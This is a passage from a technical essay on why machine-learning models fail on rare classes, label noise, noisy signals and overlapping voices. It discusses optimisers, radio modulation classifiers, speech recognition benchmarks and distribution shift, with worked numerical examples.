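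Mobileye has a commercial interest in this analysis. Shashua is its co-founder and chief executive and Shalev-Shwartz its chief technology officer, according to CTech's *Mobileye's Mathematical Approach is the Key to the Autonomous Vehicle Revolution*. The company published the analysis alongside the launch of Meteor and Genario, and the analysis ends by directing readers to Meteor. Mobileye's *Diagnosing the Long Tail* presents both as part of the company's approach to rare driving scenes. The two men have held similar views for a decade. Their 2016 paper, *On the Sample Complexity of End-to-end Training vs. Semantic Abstraction Training*, described tasks on which a single system trained from start to finish needs exponentially more examples than one built from separately meaningful parts. None of this makes the algebra wrong, but they report no experiment with it, and they acknowledge that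 their further claim, that deeper networks would suffer even more, is a conjecture.

### Label errors that bury a rare class

Quadratic scaling is better established for a related problem. In *Rare-Tail Statistics For Learning Biased Gaussian Halfspaces with Label Noise*, the inputs are points drawn from a normal distribution in d dimensions. A flat boundary far from the distribution's centre cuts off a small share p of them as the rare class, and the learner must find which way the boundary faces.

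Suppose at first that all labels are correct. One simple method averages only the rare points. They all lie far out on the same side, so their average gives the direction towards them, and its SNR grows as √(pN) for N examples, as in the village-name calculation. Another method averages all the points after reversing the sign of one class. The common points add a lot of random variation and almost no information about the boundary, so the SNR grows only as p√N. To reach the same accuracy, the first method needs on the order of d/p examples and the second d/p². For d = 1,000 and p = 1 in 10,000, that is 10 million examples for the first method and 100 billion for the second, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

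Random label errors remove the first method's advantage, because mislabelled common points outnumber the truly rare ones and pull the average back towards the centre. The method then needs on the order of d/p² examples too. The paper also cites a lower bound by Diakonikolas and colleagues for efficient methods that use the data only through averages, which include gradient methods. When the required accuracy is comparable to p, these methods need at least on the order of √d/p² examples, even though on the order of d/p examples would contain enough information. The limit therefore comes from the methods rather than the data, a distinction that Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua do not draw.

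Errors near the boundary do much less harm than purely random ones. Careful annotators mostly make mistakes on borderline cases, which here lie on the same side of the centre as the rare class, so points wrongly labelled rare still pull the average in the right direction. *Rare-Tail Statistics* proves that averaging the points labelled rare again needs only about d/p examples, provided that the error rate keeps falling with distance from the boundary. This holds even if labels right at the boundary are almost as likely to be wrong as right. A developer can therefore avoid the quadratic data requirement by using about d/p examples from careful annotators to find the approximate direction, then refining it efficiently with examples that have purely random errors.

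The result supports the quadratic scaling in a harder problem than the one Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua studied. Here, the learner can't distinguish a mislabelled common point from a rare point until it has found the boundary. In Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's problem, the ambiguous junction is a single tight cluster of inputs that makes up 90% of the data, so a learner could easily recognise those examples and set them aside.

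### Optimisers and rare classes

Experiments show that gradient descent makes little progress on rare cases, but they point to another cause. An optimiser is the rule that turns gradients into parameter changes. SGD is the simplest, but language model developers more often use Adam. In *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*, Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024) trained GPT2-Small, a small language model, on Wikipedia text with each optimiser. They sorted the tokens by frequency and divided them into groups that each made up about a tenth of the text. SGD made little or no progress on the groups with the rarest tokens, while Adam made progress on all of them.

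To check that frequency was responsible, they created the same imbalance in images. They started with the ten digit classes of MNIST, which have about 5,000 images each. They added about 10,000 new classes of five images each by copying digits and putting a small barcode in the corner, so the rare classes made up half the data. On the original digits, gradient descent and Adam both reduced the training loss to zero. On the extended set, gradient descent made almost no progress on the rare half, while Adam progressed on both halves. A larger network trained on ImageNet photographs gave a similar result. SGD and Adam performed about equally when all classes were equally common, but Adam did better when the class frequencies followed Zipf's law.

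Several of these experiments, including the one with barcodes, computed each gradient from the whole training set instead of a few random examples. This full-batch training has no random walk because it involves no random sampling, yet gradient descent was still slow on the rare classes. The mechanism proposed by Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua therefore can't explain these results, though it might add to the problem when training uses small samples.

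Kunstner and colleagues attribute the slowness to the size of the steps. Suppose each class depends on its own parameter, and one class makes up 10% of the data while another makes up one example in a million. The average loss weights each class by its frequency, so the gradient for the rare class's parameter is 100,000 times smaller. A step size large enough to compensate would make the common class's parameter overshoot. With the ideal step size for the common class, that class's parameter can reach its best value in one step, but the rare class's parameter covers 1/100,000 of the remaining distance in each step and takes about 69,000 steps to get halfway.

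Adam divides each parameter's update by a running average of its recent size, so a parameter with small but consistent gradients still moves at a normal speed. Kunstner and colleagues found that sign descent, a simpler method that uses only the sign of each gradient, behaved much like Adam. They also proved how fast the loss falls in an idealised case where every class has one distinct input and training steps are infinitely small. With gradient descent, the loss on a class with frequency p falls in proportion to 1/(pt) after training time t, so a class 100 times rarer takes 100 times as long to reach the same loss. With sign descent, the loss falls exponentially, at a rate that does not depend on p.

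Multiplying a parameter's updates by a fixed number doesn't change their signal-to-noise ratio. Adam's success with rare classes therefore suggests that much of gradient descent's difficulty comes from steps that are too small rather than from noise that hides the signal. Weighting rare classes more heavily in the loss also improved SGD, as this explanation predicts.

The explanation has limits. Imbalance does not always slow gradient descent, which can fit every class quickly if the examples have almost nothing in common. Kunstner and colleagues mainly measured how well the models fitted their training data, although GPT2-Small's loss on new text followed a similar pattern. They do not claim that imbalance is the only reason Adam does better than gradient descent.

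#### How the shape of the tail matters

Kunstner and Bach later calculated how the advantage depends on the tail. They analysed a simple model that predicts the next token from the current one, and trained it on the full data set at every step, again without sampling noise. With gradient descent, the excess loss (the part above the lowest this model could reach) falls as T^(−1/2) for β = 2 and T^(−1/5) for β = 1.25, the same rates that rarity alone gives in the earlier table. Improvement can therefore follow a slow power law even without noise from ambiguous examples.

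At β = 1, which is close to the token frequencies in real text, training speed also depends on vocabulary size. For 32,000 tokens, their formulas imply that reducing the excess loss to a tenth of its initial value takes roughly 5,700 steps with gradient descent and 210 with sign descent. If the vocabulary were 100 times larger, gradient descent would need about 63 times as many steps and sign descent ten times as many. At β = 2, sign descent still needs more steps as the vocabulary grows but gradient descent does not, so gradient descent needs fewer steps when the vocabulary is large enough. Sign descent also needs a step size tuned to the planned length of training, since it otherwise ends up jumping back and forth around the best values.

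#### From single parameters to whole directions

Adam rescales each parameter separately, but a network may store a fact across many parameters. Muon, a newer optimiser, addresses this by treating a layer's parameters as a matrix. At each step, it splits the accumulated gradient into independent directions of very different strengths, then moves the matrix equally far along all of them.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning*, argue that Muon helps models learn rare facts. In their account, some of a language model's matrices work as a memory, and each fact adds one pattern linking a subject to an answer, such as the United Nations to the city where it has its headquarters. Common facts produce the strongest directions in the gradient, and Muon stops them from dominating the update. In a test that required factual knowledge, Muon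 and Adam both did well on common classes, but Muon did better on rare ones.

They also trained a language model with 160 million parameters for 10,000 steps, applying Muon to different parts of it. A lower loss on new text is better:

| Matrices trained with Muon (the rest with Adam) | Loss on new text |
|---|---|
| None | 3.92 |
| Those that decide which earlier tokens to attend to | 3.89 |
| Those that Wang and colleagues regard as memory | 3.59 |
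| All of these | 3.57 |

Nearly all of the benefit came from the memory matrices, which fits the explanation. But these losses are averages over all tokens, so they don't show how much of the improvement was on rare facts. A weak direction may be either a rare fact or noise from accidents of the training examples, so making every direction equally strong could also amplify the noise.

### Learning the signal or memorising the noise

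A line of theory examines when a network learns a real pattern and when it memorises such accidents. Its SNR refers to literal noise in the input, but it shows how that noise affects training. *Benign Overfitting in Two-layer Convolutional Neural Networks* (Cao, Chen and colleagues, 2022) studied artificial images with two patches, one containing a fixed pattern that determines the label and the other containing random noise. It defines SNR as the length of the pattern divided by the typical length of the noise, which is a ratio of amplitudes, not power.

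A network with enough parameters can fit the training set in two ways. It can learn the pattern, which also works on new images, or it can memorise the noise patch of each image, which is useless for new ones. Every image pushes the network towards the pattern, but only one image pushes it towards any particular noise patch. More examples therefore favour the pattern, while stronger noise favours memorisation. Cao and colleagues prove that the network learns the pattern if

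n × SNR^q

is large enough, where n is the number of training images and q, a number above 2, describes how sharply the neurons respond to strong inputs. If the product is too small, the network memorises the noise and its loss on new images stays high. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, with q = 3 an SNR of 0.1 in the input (−20 dB) requires about 1,000 images, and an SNR of 0.01 (−40 dB) requires about a million. The training loss approaches zero in both cases, so it gives a developer no warning.

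The proof includes no rare class, but it suggests that rarity and noise could each multiply the amount of data needed. If only a share p of the n images contained a certain pattern, only about pn examples would help the network learn it, and the product n × SNR^q would become pn × SNR^q. At an SNR of 0.1, a pattern present in one image in 10,000 would then need about 10 million images, compared with 1,000 if every image contained it.

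Adding label errors during training can help a network learn a weak signal. In *How Does Label Noise Gradient Descent Improve Generalization*, Huang, Han and colleagues (2025) used similar two-patch images with an SNR too low for ordinary gradient descent. They proved that ordinary training fits the training set almost perfectly but has an error of at least 24% on new images, where guessing would give 50%. They then analysed training that flips a small random selection of labels at every step. When an image's label flips, the update partly undoes what the network had memorised about that image's noise. The pattern survives because most of the other images keep their correct labels and reinforce it at the same step. In the theory, the error on new images approaches zero as the number of dimensions grows relative to the square of the number of images. They also tested the method on CIFAR-10,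 a set of small photographs, after adding noise to the fine detail. It outperformed ordinary training by a margin that grew with the strength of the noise.

The same method could be harmful on long-tailed data. It works by stopping the network from relying on single examples, and a singleton has no other example to support it.

Methods that rely on the order of learning have a similar weakness. *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* (2025) proves that a network trained on two-patch images, some with permanently wrong labels, learns in two stages. It first learns the pattern from the correctly labelled images and classifies the mislabelled ones by their true class. Later it memorises some of the wrong labels, and its error on test images rises to at least half the rate of wrong labels. The test images in this proof reuse noise from the training set, which makes the memorisation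 especially harmful. The result supports the common practices of stopping training early and discarding examples whose loss is still high.

Both practices rely on the assumption that any example the network learns late is mislabelled. In that proof, every correctly labelled image has one of two patterns, so none is rare. In the experiments by Kunstner and colleagues, gradient descent also learned correctly labelled rare classes late. A developer who stopped training early, or deleted the examples with a high loss, would lose those classes along with the labelling errors.

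### Where the analogy breaks down

The analogy counts updates from other data only as noise. This suits Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's artificial network, where the labels of the rare inputs are arbitrary and learning one doesn't help with another. In real data, common examples also teach features that rare cases use, as the familiar sentences did in Laurent and colleagues' artificial language. Even a little of this help from each common example can outweigh the rare examples. Suppose a case has a probability of one in a million, and each other example pushes the parameters in the right direction 1/100,000 as much as a rare example does. Together, the other examples then contribute ten times as much signal as the rare ones.

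Common examples can also push the model consistently in the wrong direction for a rare case. A speech recogniser trained almost entirely on single voices learns to produce a single transcript for each recording, which is wrong when two people talk at once. These pushes are a bias rather than noise because they do not cancel. Their total grows in proportion to T, as the signal does, so more data with the same mix would not make the signal stand out.

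A case that never appears in training, such as snow for the fleet that records only in a Phoenix summer, provides no signal of its own, however long training lasts. Adam and Muon can enlarge a weak update, but they don't help here because the missing case produces no update. The model's driving in snow depends entirely on what it learned from dry roads.

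## Noisy inputs and overlapping signals

Noise can raise the information limit, which is the lowest error a model can reach with any number of training examples. Only error above that limit is a failure of learning, so it matters how much of the error on noisy inputs is unavoidable.

### The information limit

A simple case shows how to calculate the unavoidable part. Suppose a transmitter sends either +A or −A, with equal probability, and the receiver gets that value plus Gaussian noise (random variation that follows a bell curve) with standard deviation s. The best rule is to decide on +A when the received number is above zero and on −A when it is below. This rule fails only when the noise pushes the number across zero, so

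error = Q(A/s)

where Q(x) is the probability that a normally distributed quantity exceeds its mean by more than x standard deviations. No method can do better from a single number, however much data it has trained on.

Now suppose that a model has learned the wrong cut-off, A/2 instead of zero. It mistakes +A for −A with probability Q(A/2s), and −A for +A with probability Q(3A/2s). Its error is the average of the two:

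| A/s | SNR in the input | Lowest possible error | Error with the wrong cut-off | Avoidable error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12 dB | 0.003% | 1.1% | 1.1 |
| 2 | 6 dB | 2.3% | 8.0% | 5.7 |
| 1 | 0 dB | 15.9% | 18.8% | 2.9 |
| 0.5 | −6 dB | 30.9% | 31.4% | 0.5 |
| 0.25 | −12 dB | 40.1% | 40.2% | 0.1 |

The model makes the same mistake in every row, but the mistake hurts performance most at 6 dB and hardly at all at −12 dB, where even the best rule does little better than guessing. A test at a very low SNR can therefore make a badly trained model look as good as a perfectly trained one.

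The lowest possible error depends on how much of the signal the receiver gets. If the transmitter repeats its value n times and the noise is independent each time, averaging the n received numbers shrinks the noise by a factor of √n, and the lowest possible error becomes Q(√n × A/s). At −6 dB, 16 repetitions reduce it from 31% to 2.3%. Extra microphones can help in a similar way, which is one reason Yang and colleagues' seven-microphone separation program recovered so many words.

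Rarity doesn't change the limit when an input is clear, as with the fallen motorcyclist, but it does when noise makes rare and common inputs look alike. Suppose A equals s and the transmitter sends +A only once in 100 times. The rule with the lowest average error is now to choose +A only when the received number is above about 2.3s. This rule misses 90% of the rare signals, and its average error of 0.95% is barely better than the 1% from always choosing −A. So a model that misses 90% of noisy rare cases may be making the best possible use of its input, if the goal is to minimize average error. A cut-off at zero would miss 16% of the rare signals, but only about one in 20 of its +A decisions would be correct.

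### Radio signals in noise

Real inputs are more complicated than a single number, and nobody knows the information limit for most of them. Radio is a good field for studying this limit because researchers can simulate signals and set the signal-to-noise ratio exactly.

A transmitter carries data by varying the strength, frequency or phase of a radio wave, and each scheme for doing this is called a modulation. A receiver that does not know a signal's modulation has to identify it before decoding the message. O'Shea, Corgan and Clancy (2016), in *Convolutional Radio Modulation Recognition Networks*, trained neural networks to identify 11 modulations at SNRs from −20 to +20 dB. At low SNRs, their best network had an advantage of 2.5 to 5 dB over classifiers that used hand-designed features, so it could reach the same accuracy with about 32 to 56% of the signal power. Some of the older classifiers'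 errors were therefore avoidable. At SNRs above about 5 dB, the two approaches performed similarly.

A few errors remained even at 18 dB, and O'Shea and colleagues argue that some of them were unavoidable. The modulation QPSK uses four phases of the wave, and 8PSK uses those four plus four more. If an 8PSK message uses only the four shared phases for the length of a clip, the clip is identical to QPSK. That should be rare, because even allowing for the unknown starting phase, a clip of eight random symbols, the shortest in the data, would look like QPSK only about once in 128 times. Two analogue modulations for voice are also identical to each other whenever the speaker pauses, because the transmitter then sends only a steady tone.

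Harper, Thornton and Larson (2023), in *Automatic Modulation Classification with Deep Neural Networks*, used a larger simulated data set with 24 modulations and 26 noise levels. Their best network's accuracy followed an S-shaped curve:

| SNR in the input | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| −20 dB | 4% |
| −12 dB | 8% |
| −8 dB | 19% |
| −4 dB | 36% |
| 0 dB | 58% |
| 4 dB | 82% |
| 8 dB | 97% |
| 12 dB and above | 99% |

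Random guessing would give 4.2%. The training set had about 1,600 examples of every modulation at every noise level, so a shortage of examples cannot explain the fall in accuracy. The network averaged 63.7% over all 26 noise levels but about 99% at signal-to-noise ratios of 8 dB and above, so the overall average depends heavily on which levels the test includes.

The results at the bottom of the curve are probably close to the information limit. At −20 dB, a receiver choosing between two opposite waveforms, both known exactly, could combine all 1,024 samples of a signal and be wrong just 0.07% of the time. A modulation classifier doesn't know the message, so it can't tell which samples to add and which to subtract. Squaring the samples removes their unknown signs, but the signal then raises the sum of the squares by less than a quarter of that sum's typical random variation. That increase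 would hardly show that a signal was present, let alone which of 24 modulations it used.

Some of the error in the middle of the curve was avoidable. At 4 dB, Harper and colleagues raised accuracy from 75% to 82% by changing the network's design. They did not calculate the highest achievable accuracy, so the remaining 18% could include both avoidable and unavoidable errors.

A single network may make avoidable errors because it has to handle every noise level. In earlier work, Harper and colleagues trained six classifiers, each for a narrow range of SNRs, and used another model to estimate a signal's SNR and choose between them. Accuracy improved slightly at most levels, but fell slightly at −8 dB and by more at −2 dB. Training on clean examples therefore probably did little to reduce the single network's accuracy on noisy ones, although each specialised classifier also had fewer examples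 to learn from.

Results on this data set have changed little since. Suman and Qu (2026), in *Cross-Validated Cross-Channel Self-Attention and Denoising for Automatic Modulation Classification*, designed a network for noisy signals. Between −8 and +2 dB, it was 2.3 to 14 percentage points more accurate than three earlier designs they retrained for comparison. But its average accuracy over all noise levels was 62.6% in repeated tests, and its best accuracy at any one level was about 98%. Both figures are slightly below Harper and colleagues' results. Suman and Qu also reviewed dozens of other models and found none that stayed accurate at both low and high SNRs.

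Such a plateau is weak evidence for an information limit. We would expect a plateau near a limit, but these networks are also small, with around 200,000 parameters, and all learned from the same simulated signals.

Suman and Qu attribute their network's performance to its noise-suppressing layers, because average accuracy fell from 63.5% to 40.4% without them. But removing these layers also removed about 85% of the network's parameters, and its highest accuracy across all noise levels fell from 98% to 73%. Since the network did much worse even on the cleanest signals, the layers must do more than suppress noise.

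### Speech in noise

Speech recognisers now cope well with moderate noise. In 2022, OpenAI released Whisper, a recogniser trained on a very large collection of loosely labelled recordings to make it robust. Lebryk, Ayllon and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models*, tested a later version of Whisper and ten other open recognisers on speeches from the European Parliament. They report that adding Gaussian noise with a tenth of the voice's power (a signal-to-noise ratio of 10 dB) had little effect on the overall word error rate (WER).

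Their brief remark gives no error rates for different noise levels, so it doesn't show where accuracy starts to fall. Gaussian noise is a steady hiss, which is also easier to ignore than a clattering kitchen. In Saini and colleagues' simulated rooms, errors more than doubled even at 14 dB or more, but those recordings also contained echo, and Lebryk and colleagues found that strong echo raised the WER of some recognisers. So echo and loud background noise are still good examples of unsolved problems, but moderate hiss on its own no longer is.

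Real recordings show a similar effect. He and colleagues compared the sound quality of recordings in their benchmark with the errors of seven systems for multi-speaker speech. To exclude other causes, they used only utterances that did not overlap with another voice or fall close to a change of speaker. Poorer sound went with more word errors in all seven systems, with rank correlations between 0.18 and 0.57 (1 would mean that the two always rise together). In six of the systems, it also went with less total time detected as speech, so these systems probably missed some speech entirely. Sound quality was only weakly related to whether the systems assigned utterances to the right speaker.

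#### When a recogniser fills in words it could not hear

A recogniser can sometimes get a word right even when noise hides it completely. This isn't always a fault, because the rest of the recording can provide evidence about the word. If noise covers the word after "she put the letter in an", a listener will guess "envelope". The information limit for a word includes this context.

Lebryk and colleagues tested for a less useful kind of guessing by silencing spoken numbers in recordings from two popular public test sets. They chose numbers because the surrounding words seldom reveal them. The most successful recognisers still produced the exact number up to about 40% of the time. Several recognisers gave the missing number a higher probability when they had the sound of the original recording than when they had only the surrounding words. This effect weakened or disappeared when a synthetic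 voice unrelated to the test set read the same sentences. The recognisers seemed to be responding to signs that a recording came from a familiar test set, though Lebryk and colleagues don't know how the recognisers acquired this behaviour.

Tests that add noise to well-known recordings may not show how well a recogniser handles noise in new ones. The Parliament test set contains many errors in its reference transcripts, and some recognisers reproduce them even though the audio contradicts them. Adding noise at 10 dB reduced the share of these errors that Canary-Qwen reproduced from 22% to 3%, but Cohere-Transcribe reproduced 29% with or without the noise. Cohere-Transcribe was evidently still responding to the test set despite the noise, so its word error rate (WER) could look better than it would on new recordings with the same amount of noise. The finding that 10 dB of noise does little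 harm may be too optimistic for the same reason.

### Why a second voice differs from random noise

An overlapping voice can have the same power as random noise but poses a different problem. Suppose the wanted signal is +1 or −1 and a louder competing signal is +2 or −2, all equally likely. The receiver gets their sum:

| Wanted signal | Competing signal | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | +2 | +3 |
| −1 | +2 | +1 |
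| +1 | −2 | −1 |
| −1 | −2 | −3 |

All four sums are different, so a receiver that knows the two possible values of each signal can recover the wanted one every time. If Gaussian noise of the same power replaced the competing signal, the SNR would still be −6 dB, but the lowest possible error rate would be 31%. The interference does less damage than noise because the receiver can use its structure.

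But using that structure requires more learning. A receiver that treats the competing signal as noise and checks only whether the sum is positive will always report the sign of the louder signal, so it will be right about the wanted signal only half the time. The correct rule is to choose +1 when the sum is +3 or −1. No single cut-off can implement this rule, just as none could separate the film reviews in Bolatov and colleagues' example.

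Similar signals are harder to separate. If two signals are each +1 or −1 at random, their sum is zero half the time. A zero shows that the signals differ but not which one is +1, so the receiver has to guess, and it gets the pair wrong a quarter of the time even without noise. Two human voices are rarely this similar, because they differ in pitch, accent and timing. But He and colleagues found that the more alike two speakers sounded, the more often all seven systems confused them, even when the speakers did not talk at the same time.

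A model given a recording of two voices also has to group the parts by speaker. If it divides the recording into ten fragments, each from one speaker, there are 2⁹, or 512, ways to group them by speaker, and many produce plausible sentences.

The quieter voice can also leave little trace in the data a recogniser receives. Many recognisers start from the logarithm of the sound's power in each frequency band. In a band where one voice has ten times the power of the other, adding the quieter one raises the level by only 0.4 dB. The quieter voice shows up mainly when the louder one pauses or has little power in that band, so the model has to learn to reconstruct it from these brief gaps.

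#### How combinations multiply

When sounds overlap, there are far more kinds of input than kinds of sound. With 1,000 sounds, there are 499,500 different pairs (1,000 × 999 ÷ 2) and more than 166 million groups of three. Even a million recordings of two overlapping sounds, divided equally among the pairs, would include each pair only about twice. Each pair also sounds different when one sound is louder or starts earlier.

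A model would never have enough data to learn every pair of sounds separately. To learn a general method for separating mixtures, it would need examples of the 1,000 sounds and enough of their mixtures. Zhou and colleagues studied this kind of composition, but a speech recogniser also has to separate the sounds. It can do this only if its training includes overlapping speech or its developers add a separation program.

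### What overlap costs current systems

MS-Bench, a benchmark by He and colleagues, shows how far current systems are from this. It contains almost 33 hours of recordings with 2 to 14 speakers, including meetings, podcasts, dinner parties and conversations in cars. To compare utterances with and without heavy overlap, He and colleagues used only pieces of audio that contained both and that a system had processed in one request.

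Under heavy overlap, the seven systems' word-recognition error rates were 27 to 39 percentage points higher, and the share of utterances they assigned to the wrong speaker was 4.2 to 19.1 points higher. They usually detected that someone was speaking but often got the start or end of an overlap wrong. They placed a boundary within half a second of the true one in only 40% to 85% of cases.

Heavy overlap made every system more likely to get words wrong and to assign speech to the wrong person. Poor sound was mainly associated with word errors. Utterances that were next to a change of speaker but did not overlap were 1.5 to 4.2 percentage points more likely to be assigned to the wrong person, with no significant change in word errors.

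Both increases were largest in the one system that used separate programs to identify who was speaking when and to transcribe the words. When two people talk at once, dividing the recording by time leaves both voices in the same segment, so the transcription program still receives a mixture. This may explain the result, although He and colleagues did not test it. The systems that handled both tasks in a single model also had large increases, so combining the tasks does not solve the problem.

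The comparison may not isolate the effect of the sound itself, because people who talk over each other often use short interjections, such as "yeah" or "no, wait", which are hard to transcribe even when nobody else is speaking. He and colleagues also did not test human listeners, so their results don't show how much of the error a better system could avoid.

### Comparing models with people

*MSI-Bench* (Xiong, Shen and colleagues, 2026) did test people. It is a benchmark for voice assistants that take part in group conversations, and it uses scripted scenes with synthetic voices. In one type of scene, the assistant needs a fact that someone mentions in the background while other people are talking. For example, at a barbecue, a neighbour by the fence says that outdoor music now has to stop by nine, while the host says in the foreground that the chicken wings will take ten minutes. The host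 then asks the assistant to switch off the speaker at whatever time "they just said over the fence". The assistant should set the speaker to stop at nine or, if it missed the time, say so and ask.

This was the hardest of the benchmark's six task types. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro did best in English but met all the requirements in only 19.8% of the scenes. The average over 15 versions of 12 models was 7.0%.

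To find out how much of the difficulty came from loudness, Xiong and colleagues took the 96 English scenes of this type and remixed each at seven SNRs. The signal here is the background speech that the assistant needs, and the noise is the speech in the foreground. The recordings were otherwise the same at every level. Three paid workers did the same task:

| SNR in the input (background speech to foreground speech) | People who caught the fact | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
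|---|---|---|
| +8 dB | 98.5% | 62.5% |
| −8 dB | 15.5% | 15.6% |

At +8 dB, where the background speech is louder than the foreground speech, people missed almost nothing, so the recordings contained the information. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which caught more of the facts than the other models in the experiment, missed more than a third. The gap of 36 percentage points therefore comes from the model rather than the recordings. With 96 scenes, the model's score is uncertain by about 10 points in either direction, which is far too little to explain the gap.

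A model might also fail because it hears the neighbour's remark but doesn't connect it with the host's request. Xiong and colleagues tested this on two other types of task by replacing the audio with a written transcript that named the speakers. The two Gemini models improved by at most 10.4 points and still failed 10% to 22% of the scenes. Many of their remaining errors therefore came from reasoning. Gemma 4-12B, a smaller open model, improved by 42 to 47 points, which suggests that its main difficulty was working out who had said what. The researchers did not repeat this test for background speech, where hearing probably matters more.

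At −8 dB, where the foreground speech is louder, the model and the people both missed about 84% of the facts, as one would expect if the recording had little usable information left. This equal performance does not show that the model had overcome its deficit, because in the example with the wrong cut-off, the badly trained model also performed almost as well as the best possible rule once the noise was strong enough.

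#### Why people are only a proxy for the limit

If people can extract a fact from a recording, the fact must be there, so human error is an upper bound on the information limit, the lowest possible error. The limit could be much lower. Apart from sampling error, the experiment therefore shows that at least 36 points of the model's error at +8 dB were avoidable. At −8 dB it doesn't show how much was avoidable, because the limit could lie anywhere below the human error of 84.5%.

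People probably fall short of the limit when voices overlap. Hearing researchers distinguish energetic masking, where a louder sound physically covers a quieter one, from informational masking, where the quieter sound is audible but the listener can't pick it out. A better listener could overcome informational masking. In the example with signals of ±1 and ±2, the wanted signal could be recovered even though it was weaker. A machine that separated voices well enough might likewise do better than people at −8 dB.

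The human figures also come from only three workers, who may have differed in hearing, headphones and attention. The voices were synthetic, and signal processing imitated their distance from the microphone. Real conversations contain other clues, such as the direction of a voice, that help people follow one speaker among several.

The four strong models that Xiong and colleagues compared scored about the same in scenes with three speakers as in scenes with two. The speakers in these scenes mostly take turns, so a third person seldom adds another simultaneous voice. But in He and colleagues' real recordings, systems tended to make more errors about who was speaking when there were more speakers. For four of the six systems, this relationship remained significant after accounting for the amount of overlap.

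### Wrong answers instead of missed words

A system that misses a fact can still respond well by admitting the miss. Gemini 3.1 Pro did this less often as the background speech became quieter, admitting 44.4% of its misses at +8 dB but only 6.2% at −8 dB. It also missed the fact more often, so the number of scenes with an unadmitted miss rose from 20 to 76 out of 96. The admission rate for OpenAI's GPT Audio 1.5 also fell, from 23.3% to 10.5%, but this change could be due to chance.

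The models also used the wrong voice more often. Xiong and colleagues counted how often the three models answered with a prominent fact from the foreground instead of the one in the background. In the barbecue example, a model making this error would base the time on the "ten minutes" for the chicken wings. The share of such answers rose from 6.9% at +8 dB to 18.4% at −8 dB. The receiver that used only the sign of the sum made the same kind of error, because it always output the louder signal.

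In the barbecue scene, the request refers to something said over the fence, so an assistant that heard nothing there can still detect that it missed something. The third model, OpenAI's GPT Realtime 2.1, admitted 42% to 56% of its misses at every level, with no clear decline as the speech became quieter, which shows that a model can keep admitting misses when the wanted speech is hard to hear.

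## How distribution shift explains the failures, and where it does not

Because an average error weights each kind of input by its frequency, it can rise between a developer's test and actual use even though the model is the same. Suppose a speech recogniser has an error of 2% on clean recordings and 40% on noisy ones:

| Share of noisy recordings | Error from clean recordings | Error from noisy recordings | Average error |
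|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.98% | 0.4% | 2.4% |
| 30% | 1.4% | 12% | 13.4% |

A developer whose test set is 1% noisy recordings will measure an error rate of 2.4%, but users who make 30% of their recordings in noisy places will experience one of 13.4%. The model's error rates on clean and noisy recordings have not changed, so the shift has only exposed a weakness the model already had.

The following formula separates this effect from others:

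error in use − error in the test = sum of (qᵢ − pᵢ)eᵢ + sum of qᵢ(fᵢ − eᵢ)

Both sums run over all the kinds of input. The shares of kind i in the test and in use are pᵢ and qᵢ, and the model's errors on that kind in the test and in use are eᵢ and fᵢ. The first sum is the effect of the changed mix. The second is zero if the model's error on each kind is the same in use as in the test. This is true in the example, so the whole rise of 11 points comes from the mix.

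The split depends on how finely the developer divides the inputs. Suppose half of the noisy test recordings are mildly noisy, with an error of 20%, and half are severely noisy, with an error of 60%, which average to the 40%. If 90% of the noisy recordings in use are severely noisy, the error on noisy recordings rises to 56%. A developer with only two categories, clean and noisy, would think the model had become worse at noisy speech, although only the mix of mild and severe noise has changed.

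### Scarce kinds and absent kinds

The changed mix does not explain why the error on noisy recordings was 40%. Suppose the developer trains a second model on a set in which 30% of the recordings are noisy, and its error is 15% on noisy recordings and still 2% on clean ones. Having too few noisy recordings in training then accounts for 25 of the original 40 percentage points. The average error in use falls from 13.4% to 5.9%.

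The two effects multiply. Having few noisy recordings in training raises the error on them, and their share in use determines how much that error raises the average. The same 25 points add 7.5 points to the average when 30% of recordings are noisy, but 0.25 points when 1% are.

Some kinds of input may be missing from both the training set and the test set, as snow is for the fleet that records only in a Phoenix summer. If they make up 5% of inputs in use and the model gets 60% of them wrong, they account for three percentage points of the average error. A developer can't predict this by reweighting the test results, because the test set has no examples from which to estimate the model's error on these inputs.

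### Types of shift

Researchers classify shifts by what changes between training and use. In the usual notation, x is an input, y is its correct answer, and P(y|x) is the probability that y is the correct answer for x.

| Type | What changes | What stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | P(x), how common each input is | P(y\|x) | A recogniser trained on audiobooks has to transcribe meetings |
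| Label shift | P(y), how common each answer is | P(x\|y), the inputs that go with each answer | A rare radio modulation becomes common |
| Subpopulation shift | The share of each subpopulation | The inputs and answers within each subpopulation | Noisy recordings go from 1% to 30% |
| Concept shift | P(y\|x) | Often P(x) | Users want the filler words that the training transcripts left out |

These types overlap. The change from 1% to 30% noisy recordings is a subpopulation shift, and it is also a covariate shift as long as the right transcript for each recording stays the same. Snow in Phoenix and overlapping voices for a recogniser trained on single readers are covariate shifts but not subpopulation shifts, because the training data contain no snow and no overlapping voices. If users ask about obscure people more often than the training text mentions them, a language model faces a subpopulation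 shift.

Label shift can change the best answer for an unclear input. In the earlier example of a transmitter that sent +A only once in 100 times, the best cut-off was about 2.3s, where s is the standard deviation of the noise. If the transmitter starts to send +A half the time, that cut-off gives an average error of 45%, while a cut-off of zero would give 16%. The probability that a received value of 1.5s came from +A rises from about 17% under the old mix to about 95% under the new one.

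### Radio signals with and without interference

A model may have high error on noisy inputs because they differ from its training data or because they are inherently hard. Researchers can separate these two causes by keeping the test inputs fixed and changing only the training data.

De Vrieze, Simić and Mähönen (2018), in *The Importance of Being Earnest*, did this with radio signals that they transmitted across a small office. A classifier had to tell apart five types of signal: four modulations on a single carrier wave, and OFDM, which spreads the data over many frequencies. A second transmitter sent an interfering signal on the same channel. The signal-to-noise ratio in the input was always 10 dB, while the signal-to-interference ratio (the power of the wanted signal divided by the power of the interfering one) varied from 5 to 20 dB. One classifier trained on recordings with interference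 and another on recordings without it. The ranges below cover three types of interfering signal:

| Signal-to-interference ratio | Accuracy with interference in training | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|
| 5 dB | 90.6–97.4% | 39.8–40.5% |
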